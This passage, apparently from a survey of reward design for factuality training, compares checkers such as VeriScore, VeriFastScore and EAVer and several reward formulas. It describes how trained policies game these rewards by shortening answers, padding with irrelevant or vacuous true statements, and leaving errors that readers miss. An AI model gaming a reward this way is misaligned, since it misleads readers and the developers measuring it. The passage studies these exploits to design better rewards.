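VeriFastScore reduces the work by using a single call to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which Rajendhran and colleagues trained to extract and judge all the claims. The claims haven't been extracted when the search begins, so the program searches for each sentence of the answer. It puts all the results, about 4,000 tokens on average, into one prompt with the answer, and the model lists the claims with a verdict on each.

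| Average per answer | VeriScore | VeriFastScore |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 37 | 1 |
| Searches | 23 | 14 |
| Time on searches | 21.4 s | 13.5 s |
| Time on model calls | 83.0 s | 9.5 s |
| Search fees | $0.017 | $0.011 |

Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast overall, though the average times in the table give a factor of about 4.5. The difference may arise because they averaged the speed-ups of individual answers. Searching takes more than half of the remaining time, so running the searches in parallel, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues do, should help considerably.

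VeriFastScore sacrifices some fidelity to VeriScore. Across individual answers, their scores had a correlation of 0.80. VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims and a different one on 18%, and it missed 15%. The correlation rose to 0.94 for the average scores of whole models, because errors on single answers partly cancel.

GRPO compares answers that one policy gives to the same prompt, which is harder than either of these comparisons. Such answers tend to be similar, so the same amount of disagreement between the two metrics matters more. If the standard deviation of VeriScore's scores were half as large within a group of these answers as across the whole test set, and the random disagreement between the metrics stayed the same size, the correlation within the group would be only about 0.55.

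VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's verdicts, so it may repeat VeriScore's mistakes, but it also makes different ones. When the first author checked 401 of its claims by hand, about 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong, and in 76% of those errors VeriFastScore had accepted a claim it should have rejected. In the 300-claim audit, VeriScore's errors were mostly claims it should have accepted but rejected.

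The same check found that VeriFastScore failed to extract some claims in 29% of the answers, and in half of those cases it listed only claims from the last few sentences. If that happened regularly, a policy could earn a high reward by putting its doubtful claims first and its safe ones last. The evidence is weak, however, because the check covered only 21 answers, and only about three of them showed this pattern.

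Rajendhran and colleagues also tried training the model to output a score directly, without listing the claims, which would have required the least computation of any reward. Its accuracy was 75% on the training data but only 45% on the test data, so they abandoned this approach. They acknowledge that VeriFastScore is still rather slow for use inside reinforcement learning because it has to write out every claim. Prompting GPT-4o, a stronger model, to do the same job without special training worked badly. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore's, and it found no claims in about 29% of the answers.

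### Collecting the evidence in advance

The searches can also happen before training. Chen, Asai and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They searched Google with the model's original reply to each prompt, saved up to ten web pages per prompt, and dropped any prompt with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks out the passages in the saved pages that best match the new rollout, so no step needs a web search.

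In the run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, this would have replaced about 160 web searches per prompt, one for each of 40 claims in 4 rollouts. It would have saved less than $500 in fees, so the main gains are speed and consistency. All rollouts for a prompt are checked against the same pages, whereas a live search may return different pages from one day to the next. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a fixed local collection for a similar reason when they trained a fact-checking model, and switched to Google only for the tests.

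The weakness is that the saved pages cover the claims in the original reply, and a new rollout may contain different ones. Suppose the original reply about Marta Lindqvist, the invented engineer from the earlier example, discussed only the Norrvik Bridge, and the saved pages do too. A new rollout then includes the claim that she won a national design prize in 1936. None of the pages mentions a prize, so whether or not the claim is true, VeriScore's rule would count it as unsupported and a checker that looks only for contradictions would let it pass.

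Chen, Asai and colleagues use the second rule. They accept that the saved pages may lack some information, but expect to catch most false statements with them. That seems reasonable for the main facts about a subject, which most pages on it will mention, but less so for minor details. The saved pages may also cover less of what the policy writes as training moves its answers away from the original replies. Dropping prompts with fewer than three pages is another limitation, because it removes the subjects with little documentation, where models are most likely to invent things.

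### Checking the whole answer at once

Chen, Asai and colleagues also skip claim extraction. They give Qwen3-32B the whole answer and eight saved passages of 512 tokens each, and use it to check whether anything in the answer contradicts the passages. They report that this handles 2 to 4 times as many answers in the same time as checking claim by claim, depending on answer length. They ran four copies of the model on 8 H100s, a quarter as many GPUs as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used for checking.

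Most of the saving comes from not reading the same evidence repeatedly. When the researchers used VeriScore as a reward for comparison, they gave the checker four 256-token passages for every claim. For an answer with 40 claims, the checker would receive about 41,000 tokens of evidence, compared with about 4,100 for the single pass.

But eight passages can't cover 40 claims well. If each passage bears on two or three claims, about half the claims go unchecked, and under the contradiction rule an unchecked claim counts in the answer's favour. The single verdict also doesn't show how many claims the answer contains or which are wrong, so a trainer can't use it to reward detail or penalize particular sentences.

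### Searching only when necessary

Two papers from September 2026 train the checker to control how much it searches. *OpenFC* (2026) does this for single claims. It can train the checker directly with reinforcement learning because the claims have known verdicts, which long answers lack. The reward is up to 1 point for the outcome of a check and up to 0.15 for efficient use of the search tool, so the checker gains little by skipping a search it needs to reach the right verdict.

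Zheng and colleagues trained a model, EAVer, to check whole answers. They found that when older methods searched for each claim separately, between 24% and 67% of the links retrieved for an answer were repeats. EAVer therefore groups claims by the person or thing they are about. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it searches for the group as a whole, writes a short note on the results, and uses the note to judge all the claims in the group. It learned this procedure by imitating 1,447 examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that was given the correct verdicts.

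The last two columns below come from FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labelled answers. The F1 score averages over supported and unsupported claims.

| Checker | Searches per answer | F1 | Unsupported claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3 |
| EAVer, 8 billion parameters | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9 |

EAVer had the best F1 score and used a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Judging from memory did not cause these errors, because the share of wrong acceptances hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule. Removing it also nearly doubled the number of searches and lowered the F1 score by about 2 points.

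That test used fixed answers, however, and a policy in training might learn to write false claims that EAVer accepts without a search.

Fewer searches also don't guarantee a faster check. The search counts don't include model calls, and EAVer has to wait for the results of each search. Its record of each check averages about 2,500 tokens on FaStFact-Bench. If the model writes most of these itself, at 100 tokens per second, checking one answer takes around 20 seconds, four times as long as in the version with 32 GPUs. But EAVer is much smaller than the models in that version, so a trainer could run many copies on the same hardware and check many answers at once.

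## How models exploit a factuality reward

Even if checking were free and every verdict correct, a policy could earn a high factuality reward with a poor answer, because factual precision measures only one part of what makes an answer good. Unlike the earlier examples of reward hacking, such exploits don't depend on a checker's mistakes.

Three of them matter most for long answers. The table illustrates each with an answer to the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes was a New York immigration lawyer, best known for defending John Lennon when the US government tried to deport him.

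| Exploit | What the reward leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saying less | How much the answer covers | "Leon Wildes is an attorney." |
| Saying true things beside the point | Whether the claims concern the question | The same sentence, then a page about immigration law |
| Saying safe generalities | Whether the claims are specific enough to be useful | "Leon Wildes advised clients on complex legal matters." |

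The page about immigration law comes from an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. A model called Wildes an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and a high detail level, but a reader would have learned almost nothing about Wildes. As an extreme case, the researchers imagine a model that answers every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article, which would score very well on both measures but be useless.

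A model can raise its factuality reward by saying less, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this before online training, when they fine-tuned their model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Picking the most precise answer favors short ones even if their claims are no more reliable, because precision varies more when there are fewer claims. If every claim has a 50% chance of being supported, the best of ten 10-claim answers averages about 74% precision, compared with about 62% for the best of ten 40-claim answers.

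Safe generalities are harder to recognize because they stay on the subject. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues show two answers to a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model made up a figure for annual emergency visits and listed the philosopher W. V. Quine as a former psychiatrist there. The trained model left out both, but it wrote that the hospital had adapted to the needs of the city and to advances in medicine, and that its location made it accessible to many people. Those statements would fit almost any large city hospital.

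The researchers taught some of this caution deliberately, by writing two demonstrations of careful reasoning for the model to imitate when it produced the fine-tuning answers. In one, the writer can't remember whether two or six people died at a labor protest in Chicago in 1886, and decides to mention only "multiple casualties". This is reasonable for a writer who is unsure, but it becomes a problem if the policy is also vague about facts it knows, which a reward for precision doesn't discourage.

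Pham and colleagues test for the emptiest sentences by giving the checker the question in place of the evidence. If the checker still accepts a sentence, they count it as vacuous, as with "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The test would probably miss the sentences about Bellevue, since nothing in the question implies that the hospital adapted to advances in medicine.

### A reward with three terms

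Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed their reward to counter these exploits:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × win

F is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the total number of claims. "Win" is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference answer from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 instead.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail. Because it is logarithmic, each further claim adds less, so going from 20 supported claims to 40 adds about as much as going from 10 to 20. The weight λ sets the importance of detail, and μ sets the importance of winning the comparison.

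This example leaves out the last term for now. One answer has 50 claims, 40 of them supported, and another has 10 claims, all supported.

| | 40 of 50 supported | 10 of 10 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Precision term alone | 0.784 | 0.909 |
| With detail, λ = 0.01 | 0.821 | 0.933 |
| With detail, λ = 0.1 | 1.156 | 1.149 |

The short answer has the higher reward at λ = 0.01, the long one is just ahead at λ = 0.1, and they tie when λ is about 0.095. Neither ranking is obviously right, because someone who wants an overview might accept ten unsupported claims to get thirty more supported ones, while someone who plans to publish the facts might not.

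The formula also determines which claims are worth adding. Suppose the policy could add one more claim, which has a probability p of being supported. The expected value of the precision term would change from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2), and this is an increase exactly when

p > F/(T + 1)

So an extra claim raises the expected reward if its probability of being supported is higher than the answer's current score. For the answer with 40 of 50 claims supported, that threshold is 78%. The precision term therefore encourages the model to omit uncertain claims, such as a half-remembered date, and to pad the answer with platitudes, which exceed the threshold in almost any answer. Amatya and colleagues similarly point out that, at a fixed precision, the first term grows with the number of claims even when λ is zero. A positive λ lowers the threshold, to about 70% for the same answer at λ = 0.1,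 so it encourages riskier claims too.

These incentives explain the form of the Leon Wildes answer. The next table compares it with three alternatives, using invented claim counts and λ = 0.01, and again omits the last term.

| Answer | Supported / all claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admits to knowing nothing about him and stops | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Gives his profession and stops | 1 / 1 | 0.507 |
| Attempts a biography | 4 / 6 | 0.588 |
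| Gives his profession and 25 facts about immigration law | 26 / 26 | 0.996 |

An answer that honestly admits ignorance gets a reward of 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. The attempted biography is probably the most useful of the four answers, but it gets a much lower reward than the answer about immigration law.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added the comparison with a reference answer to prevent this. The original model writes its own answer to the question, then judges whether the rollout is better. They instruct it not to let length influence its decision and not to check facts, since VeriScore does that. Using the original model as the judge meant they didn't have to run a separate model to write the reference answers.

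They set μ to 0.1, so a win adds much less to the reward than the 0.41 gap between the last two answers in the table. But rollouts to the same prompt often have similar precision. By the earlier estimate, chance alone makes the precision of 40-claim answers vary with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a win will often change the ranking. When one rollout goes much further off the subject than the others, though, the precision term can outweigh the judge's preference. In the smaller rerun by Amatya and colleagues, the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

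The judge's verdict also has only two values. If all four rollouts for a prompt beat the reference answer, the term adds the same 0.1 to each and doesn't change their advantages. The term can discourage answers worse than the original model's, but it can't reward further improvement.

### What each term did

To see the effect of each term, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five versions of the reward. Another model wrote the training questions in the style of real users' requests. The tests used the same six benchmarks and measures as the earlier comparison of reasoning models, again with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives averages over the benchmarks, so precision doesn't exactly match the claim counts beside it.

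| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
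| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

With the precision term alone, precision rose by almost 25 points and unsupported claims fell by more than half, but the judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not. The policy wrote more supported claims than the original model, and far more than the fine-tuned model that online training started from, so it did not exploit the reward by saying less. The 1 in the denominator may have helped prevent this, because it penalizes very short answers. The experiment by Pham and colleagues gives stronger evidence of this exploit, because the policy shrank its answers to 14 words.

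Adding the detail term raised precision to 74.5%, even though a policy that writes more claims would be expected to make more mistakes. The answers gained an average of 8.3 supported claims and only 0.4 unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net addition was supported. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be that reliable on so many additional specific facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the policy had inflated its precision and detail scores by adding general, correct statements that were less relevant to the question. The win rate fell to 36.9%, the lowest in the table.

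The relevance term reversed the decline. The policy trained with it has a win rate of 54.4%, compared with 43.5% for the policy trained without it. Their factuality results are almost the same, with a precision of 68.1% and 69.7% respectively and about 30 supported claims each. A developer who looked only at VeriScore would have chosen the policy without the relevance term.

Giving more weight to detail brought the problem back. At λ = 0.1, the policy wrote 44.2 supported claims per answer, 88% more than the original model, and precision barely changed, but the win rate dropped to 45.7%. At λ = 0.01, the win rate stayed slightly above 50%. The researchers consider the two policies with win rates above 50% reasonable choices, depending on whether a developer prefers accuracy or detail. Their main results use the one with no detail term, which did better than the original model on precision,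 detail and win rate. Their offline version did not improve on all three.

The reported win rates have no margins of error. Five of the benchmarks have between 141 and 532 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone probably gives an average win rate a standard error of around 1.5 points. The large differences in the table are much bigger than that, but 51.8% is too close to 50% to count as an improvement. Another training run with the same reward might also give somewhat different results.

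### Why better scores came with worse answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute the low win rates to irrelevant statements, but they don't report how many there were. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o preferred answers with the invented details that training had removed. The original model's answers were full of invented names, dates and figures, and GPT-4o had already preferred both reasoning models to their more accurate counterparts.

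That could explain part of the drop from 50% to 43.5%, but not the other results. The policies trained with and without the relevance term wrote almost the same number of unsupported claims, so a preference for invented detail can't explain the 11-point difference between their win rates. It also can't explain why the win rate fell again when the detail term was added, since the number of unsupported claims hardly changed. Irrelevant or empty statements explain both results better.

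The recovery with the relevance term is harder to interpret, because the judge in the reward didn't measure relevance separately. It chose the better answer overall, without checking facts. A policy could win more often by staying on the subject, or by using headings, a confident tone and a neat conclusion. GPT-4o may favor the same features as the Llama judge, so a win rate of 54.4% doesn't prove that the answers became more relevant.

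Results on individual benchmarks suggest that some of the problem remained. Factory-Hard consists of difficult, human-checked prompts, and the original model did worse on it than on any other benchmark. Training with the precision and relevance terms raised precision on Factory-Hard from 22.2% to 54.8%, the largest gain on any benchmark, and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. But it was also the only benchmark with a win rate below 50%, at 47.1%.

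The policy produced the twelve extra supported claims without a search tool, and its training prompts came without reference texts. It may have already known some of these facts and left them out before. In the Bellevue example, the trained model added the hospital's address, which the original model had omitted. But on subjects that a model knows little about, general statements are the easiest source of supported claims, and the low win rate would make sense if the policy added such statements. Only a count of the irrelevant and general claims would show where the extra claims came from.

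The choice of training prompts may have contributed. The examples that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues published include questions about why some materials conduct electricity better than others and how credit card interest works. Such questions call for general statements, so a relevance judge has no reason to mark them down. A policy that learns to write this way could also do so when asked about a particular lawyer, where general statements are padding.

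### One checker for training and testing

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human validation, which they attribute to the cost of checking long answers by hand. So no person confirmed that the trained model's answers were more accurate, or that readers found them at least as useful.

They also acknowledge that the policy may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks during training, and that they then used VeriScore to measure the result. To reduce this risk, they used different models for training and testing. The tests used the original VeriScore's smaller models instead of Llama-3.3-70B to check claims, and GPT-4o instead of Llama-3.1-8B to compare answers.

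This helps against the peculiarities of a single model. If the policy had learned a phrase that fooled only Llama-3.3-70B, for example, the gain would probably have disappeared in the tests. But this safeguard doesn't help against flaws that both versions of VeriScore share, such as rejecting true claims that the search can't confirm.

If the policy learned to avoid obscure facts for that reason, measured precision would rise in the tests too, without the answers becoming more truthful. Some of the 23-point gain could come from this. Human readers with good sources could investigate by fact-checking the answers, and even a few hundred would be informative. At the earlier estimate of $4 per answer, checking 200 answers from each model would cost about $1,600.

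### Errors that readers miss

A factuality reward also doesn't account for how easily a reader could notice an error. The original model's answer about Bellevue calls Quine a psychiatrist, which anyone who has heard of him will doubt, but few readers would question a wrong number of emergency visits. A precision score counts the two errors equally. If training mainly removes errors that readers would have noticed, the answers will contain fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be harder to spot.

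Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied this with questions about images. Their dataset has 2,728 items, including 1,114 with errors that people readily notice and 715 with errors that they tend to miss. Five volunteers judged each item within 20 seconds. An error counted as obvious if at least four judged it correctly, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. For one photograph of a boat, 80% of the volunteers rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was made of wood.

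They then trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. In the ordinary version, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Their own version, DAPO-V, adds a penalty for wrong answers that grows with human difficulty:

reward = 1 for a correct answer, −k(1 − a) for a wrong one

Here a is the share of volunteers who judged the item correctly, and k is a weight that rises during training if the policy makes too many hard-to-spot errors and falls if it makes few. With k at 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 for a wrong answer about the sky and 0.4 for one about the boat's material.

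The method subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing would cancel the extra penalty. All the rollouts in a group answer the same question, so every wrong one gets the same penalty, whether its error is subtle or obvious. The method makes the policy learn more from questions on which people tend to miss the error.

Pang and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the errors that remained in the 8-billion-parameter model's descriptions. They had each version of the model describe the same images and picked out 100 sentences with errors from each version. Ten participants judged whether the sentences matched the images, without knowing which version had written them.

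| Training | Correct on obvious items (%) | Correct on elusive items (%) | Remaining errors that people caught (%) | Time per judgement (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 32.7 | 70.0 | 12.4 |
| Correctness only | 80.6 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 13.2 |
| Extra penalty for elusive errors | 82.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 | 11.8 |

Training for correctness alone made the model more accurate on both kinds of item, but people caught a smaller share of its remaining errors. Part of the reason may be that obvious errors fell by 58% and elusive ones by only 36%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of item, elusive errors would rise from 59% to 69% of all errors. With the extra penalty they would make up 66%, still more than before training, yet people caught a larger share of that version's errors than of the original model's. The mix of errors can't explain that improvement, so either the errors in the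 descriptions changed in some other way or the difference is due to chance.

With only 100 sentences from each version, treated as independent tests, the difference between two detection rates has a standard error of roughly 6 to 7 points. The drop from 70% to 60% could easily be chance, but the 17-point gap between the two kinds of training is less likely to be. The prompt for the descriptions also included an instruction to make bold inferences about unclear details, so the errors may not be typical of ordinary use. The accuracy results are more reliable. On all three models, the extra penalty raised accuracy on elusive items by 6 to 10 points compared with training for correctness alone.

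The study gives a reason to expect the same problem in long text, where a reward for precision also treats all errors alike, but it doesn't show that the problem occurs there. The volunteers could see the image, while someone reading a biography has nothing to compare it with, so a larger share of the errors in text may be elusive from the start. Nobody asked readers to find the errors that remained in the answers from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model.

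The remedy would also be hard to apply to long answers. Every question in the image dataset has a reference answer, and the volunteers' judgements were available before training. Each long rollout contains new claims, so a trainer would need another model to predict which errors readers would miss. The penalty would also have to apply to individual claims, since one answer can contain both kinds of error.

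An inaccurate checker would add to the difficulty. If VeriScore accepts a plausible false claim, the policy receives no penalty, however heavily that claim is weighted. If VeriScore rejects a true claim about an obscure person because its search found nothing, the penalty might be among the largest, because readers would also find the claim hard to check. This would strengthen the policy's incentive to avoid obscure facts and write safe generalities instead.

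## Rewards that judge the whole answer or its coverage

A reward for factual precision lets a policy dilute its errors with true statements about something else. Chen, Asai and colleagues removed this incentive by giving no partial credit. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is

reward = 1 if no retrieved passage contradicts the answer, otherwise 0

Padding can't make up for an error that the checker has found, and it can't raise the reward of an answer that already passes.

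The checker compares the whole answer with web passages saved before training. It fails an answer for a wrong date, name, cause or attribution, but not for omissions, reasonable inferences or information that the passages don't mention.

### Fewer errors at little cost to general quality

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO, a KL penalty and eight rollouts per prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models with two other rewards, VeriScore and an LLM judge's rating of overall quality. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's hallucination rates on biographies and on WildHallucinations, a set of questions about real people, places and things, many of them obscure. The last column shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions.

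| Training | Biographies (%) | WildHallucinations (%) | Average (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| LLM judge as reward | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore as reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 53.9 |

The binary reward and VeriScore reduced hallucinations by similar amounts, and almost all of the difference between them came from biographies. The gap was much larger on AlpacaEval, where the model trained with VeriScore lost 12.5 points and the model trained with the binary reward lost less than one point. Training with the LLM judge made hallucinations slightly worse. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

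On biographies, the average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy therefore shortened its answers mainly by making fewer incorrect claims, about 16 fewer per answer.

The table makes the comparison with VeriScore look clearer than it is. The researchers stopped a run if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, and they ended the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, half the usual number. By then it had removed almost as many hallucinations as the binary reward did in a full run. They used the same benchmarks to decide when to stop and to report final scores, so those scores aren't an independent test of whether the model kept its abilities. The VeriScore reward, as they describe it, also had no relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found that a precision reward without one lowers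 the win rate, and that adding one restores it. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment; Amatya and colleagues reran five other methods.

The same reward applies to short questions. "I don't know" doesn't contradict any passage, so it always earns 1, while an attempt that is right with probability p earns p on average. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time when it had the option. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% (calculated from the reported figures). When the researchers required a guess, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had not forgotten the answers.

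### What keeps the policy from saying nothing

Judged by the reward alone, declining is never worse than answering. The KL penalty is what keeps the policy answering. For an objective of reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible policy has a known form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β at 0.001, the exponential multiplies the original model's odds of a passing answer over a failing one by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The ideal policy is therefore the original model with its failing answers removed. The passing answers keep their original proportions, so the reward doesn't favor a bland one over a detailed one.

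The remaining answers would still be shorter on average, because long answers fail more often. Suppose the original model writes 30 claims in 99% of its answers and 3 claims in the other 1%. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, short answers make up 4% of the answers in which every claim passes. If the chance is 60%, as it might be for claims about an obscure person, they make up 99.99%. Even perfect training would therefore drastically shorten answers on topics where the model is unreliable and barely shorten the rest, which is a fairly sensible pattern for readers.

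Real training doesn't reach this ideal. In one test with β at 0.001, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Tripling β prevented this. The main run of the 8-billion-parameter model also used 0.001 but didn't have the same problem, so the safe value may depend on the model or on when training stops. The failed test shows that the binary reward's resistance to reward hacking depends on the penalty, although Chen, Asai and colleagues describe that resistance as inherent.

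A policy can also pass the binary reward with safe generalities, such as "Leon Wildes advised clients on complex legal matters", because they contradict nothing, or with invented details that no saved passage addresses. VeriScore gives a policy a reason to avoid obscure facts, but the binary reward lets it assert obscure details freely, whether or not they are true.

Some evidence suggests that the policy didn't exploit this during training. The final tests counted a claim as wrong unless retrieved evidence supported it, and the hallucination rate still fell by 24 points. If the policy had replaced its contradicted claims with invented claims that couldn't be checked, the rate would have stayed high. The policy might still learn to do this in a longer run.

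Three variants of the reward help to show which parts of the design matter:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| VeriScore's precision, converted to 1 or 0 at a threshold of 0.5 | Still sensitive to style, with lower general quality |
| Share of claims that no passage contradicts | The policy added true but less relevant statements |
| A 0–10 factuality rating from the same checker | The policy adopted styles that the checker favored |

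Neither a two-valued reward nor judging the whole answer at once was enough by itself. A policy can still get a poor answer past a threshold of 0.5 by padding it, whereas the binary reward requires the checker to find no errors.

### Few long answers are flawless

A reward this strict can fail most answers even when most claims are right. If each of 30 claims is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of answers have no errors. When all eight rollouts for a prompt fail, or all eight pass, the policy learns nothing from them. The table assumes a perfect checker and 30 claims per answer.

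| Claims that are right | Flawless answers | Groups of eight with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 9% |
| 95% | 21% | 14% |
| 90% | 4% | 71% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 99% |

A model that gets a fifth of its claims wrong would learn from only one group in a hundred. The original Qwen3-8B got about 70% of its biography claims wrong, so a perfect checker would almost never have rewarded its biographies.

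Training probably worked because the prompts were easier than that and the checker let unaddressed claims pass. If 80% of claims are right and the checker catches a quarter of the false ones, each claim passes with probability 0.95, and 21% of answers earn a reward instead of 0.1%. Nearly all of the rewarded answers contain errors, but usually fewer than the answers that fail, so the policy can still improve. A more thorough checker would make the rewards more accurate but could leave almost no groups to learn from.

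Chen, Asai and colleagues had a related problem with offline training. They did not use the binary reward for DPO or for fine-tuning on the best answers, because rewards of only 0 and 1 made collecting training data inefficient. In DPO, for instance, a prompt whose eight answers all pass or all fail yields no preference pair.

### A checklist for each question

The binary reward gives no extra credit for adding a missing fact. Its checker would pass the earlier answer about thalidomide, which described the drug as a sedative for morning sickness but left out the birth defects. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reward such facts directly with rubrics, because their earlier all-or-nothing reward had made answers shorter.

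GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a list of points that a good answer should cover, using a reference document if there is one. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merges the lists, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. It marks a point as required if either list did, and otherwise as optional. Another model then judges which points an answer covers:

coverage = 0.8 × (required points covered / all required points), if any are missing
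coverage = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / all optional points), if none are missing

Suppose the thalidomide rubric has four required points: the drug was a sedative, doctors recommended it for morning sickness, it caused birth defects, and its maker withdrew it in 1961. Its two optional points are the drug's later use against leprosy and against a bone marrow cancer. The earlier answer covers two required points and scores 0.4, although its precision is 1. Mentioning leprosy wouldn't raise its score until it covered all four required points.

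The researchers combined coverage C with a grounding score G, which is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise. G is stricter than the binary reward above, because a single unsupported sentence makes it 0 even if nothing contradicts that sentence. F is the number of supported sentences, and "win" is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

| Name used here | Reward |
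|---|---|
| Grounding only | G |
| Grounding with general measures | G + 0.1 × log(1 + F) + 0.1 × win |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.5 × G + 0.5 × C |
| Soft mixture | 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × win |
| Rubric only | C |

The second reward adapts the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, with G in place of precision.

In the soft mixture, an unsupported sentence lowers the answer's reward by up to half a point but doesn't cancel its credit for coverage. If a rubric has ten required points, covering one more adds 0.4 × 0.8 / 10, or 0.032. Whether guessing at a point is worthwhile depends on how likely the rest of the answer is to be fully grounded. If that chance is 80%, the guess must be at least 92% likely to be supported. If it is 27%, the guess only needs to be 76% likely. Once an answer contains an unsupported sentence, further guesses carry no penalty.

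### Grounding against coverage

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 prompts, half with a source document. They tested it on four benchmarks: FACTS Grounding, LongFact, and biographies written with and without the subject's Wikipedia article. The fourth column, calculated from the paper's separate results, leaves out the biographies written without the article.

| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Coverage on the other three benchmarks | Claims per answer |
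|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.48 | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.43 | 11.7 |
| Grounding with general measures | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.55 | 19.9 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.63 | 23.0 |
| Soft mixture | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.65 | 24.9 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.71 | 36.0 |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers but lowered coverage by more than a quarter. Rewarding the rubric alone raised coverage and lowered the share of fully grounded answers. The soft mixture improved both measures, though its gain in grounding was modest.

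Most of the fall in coverage comes from the benchmark left out of the fourth column, which tests biographies written from memory. On it, the untrained model's coverage was 0.39 and every trained version's was about 0.04, even when the reward was coverage itself. A drop this uniform looks more like a difference in how the researchers tested the untrained model than an effect of any reward. Without this benchmark, grounding-only training lowers coverage by 0.05 instead of 0.125, and the rubric rewards look considerably better.

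Still, hardly any of the biographies that the trained Qwen models wrote from memory were fully grounded. This is discouraging because most factuality training aims to improve this task. The researchers attribute the result to how little the models knew about the people, which the training did not address.

They repeated the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Grounding-only training gave a grounding score of 0.512 and a coverage of 0.163. Adding the rubric with equal weight raised coverage to 0.457 and lowered grounding only slightly, to 0.499. In early grounding-only runs, the model's answers had shrunk within a few steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

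### A long answer has more chances to fail

The rubric-only results look alarming, but the grounding score depends heavily on length. By the same calculation as for the binary reward, a model that writes three times as many claims will produce fewer flawless answers even if each claim is just as reliable. Reversing the calculation gives a rough estimate of reliability per claim:

support per claim ≈ (share of fully grounded answers)^(1 / claims per answer)

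On FACTS Grounding, where the model has a source document, Qwen3-4B's results become:

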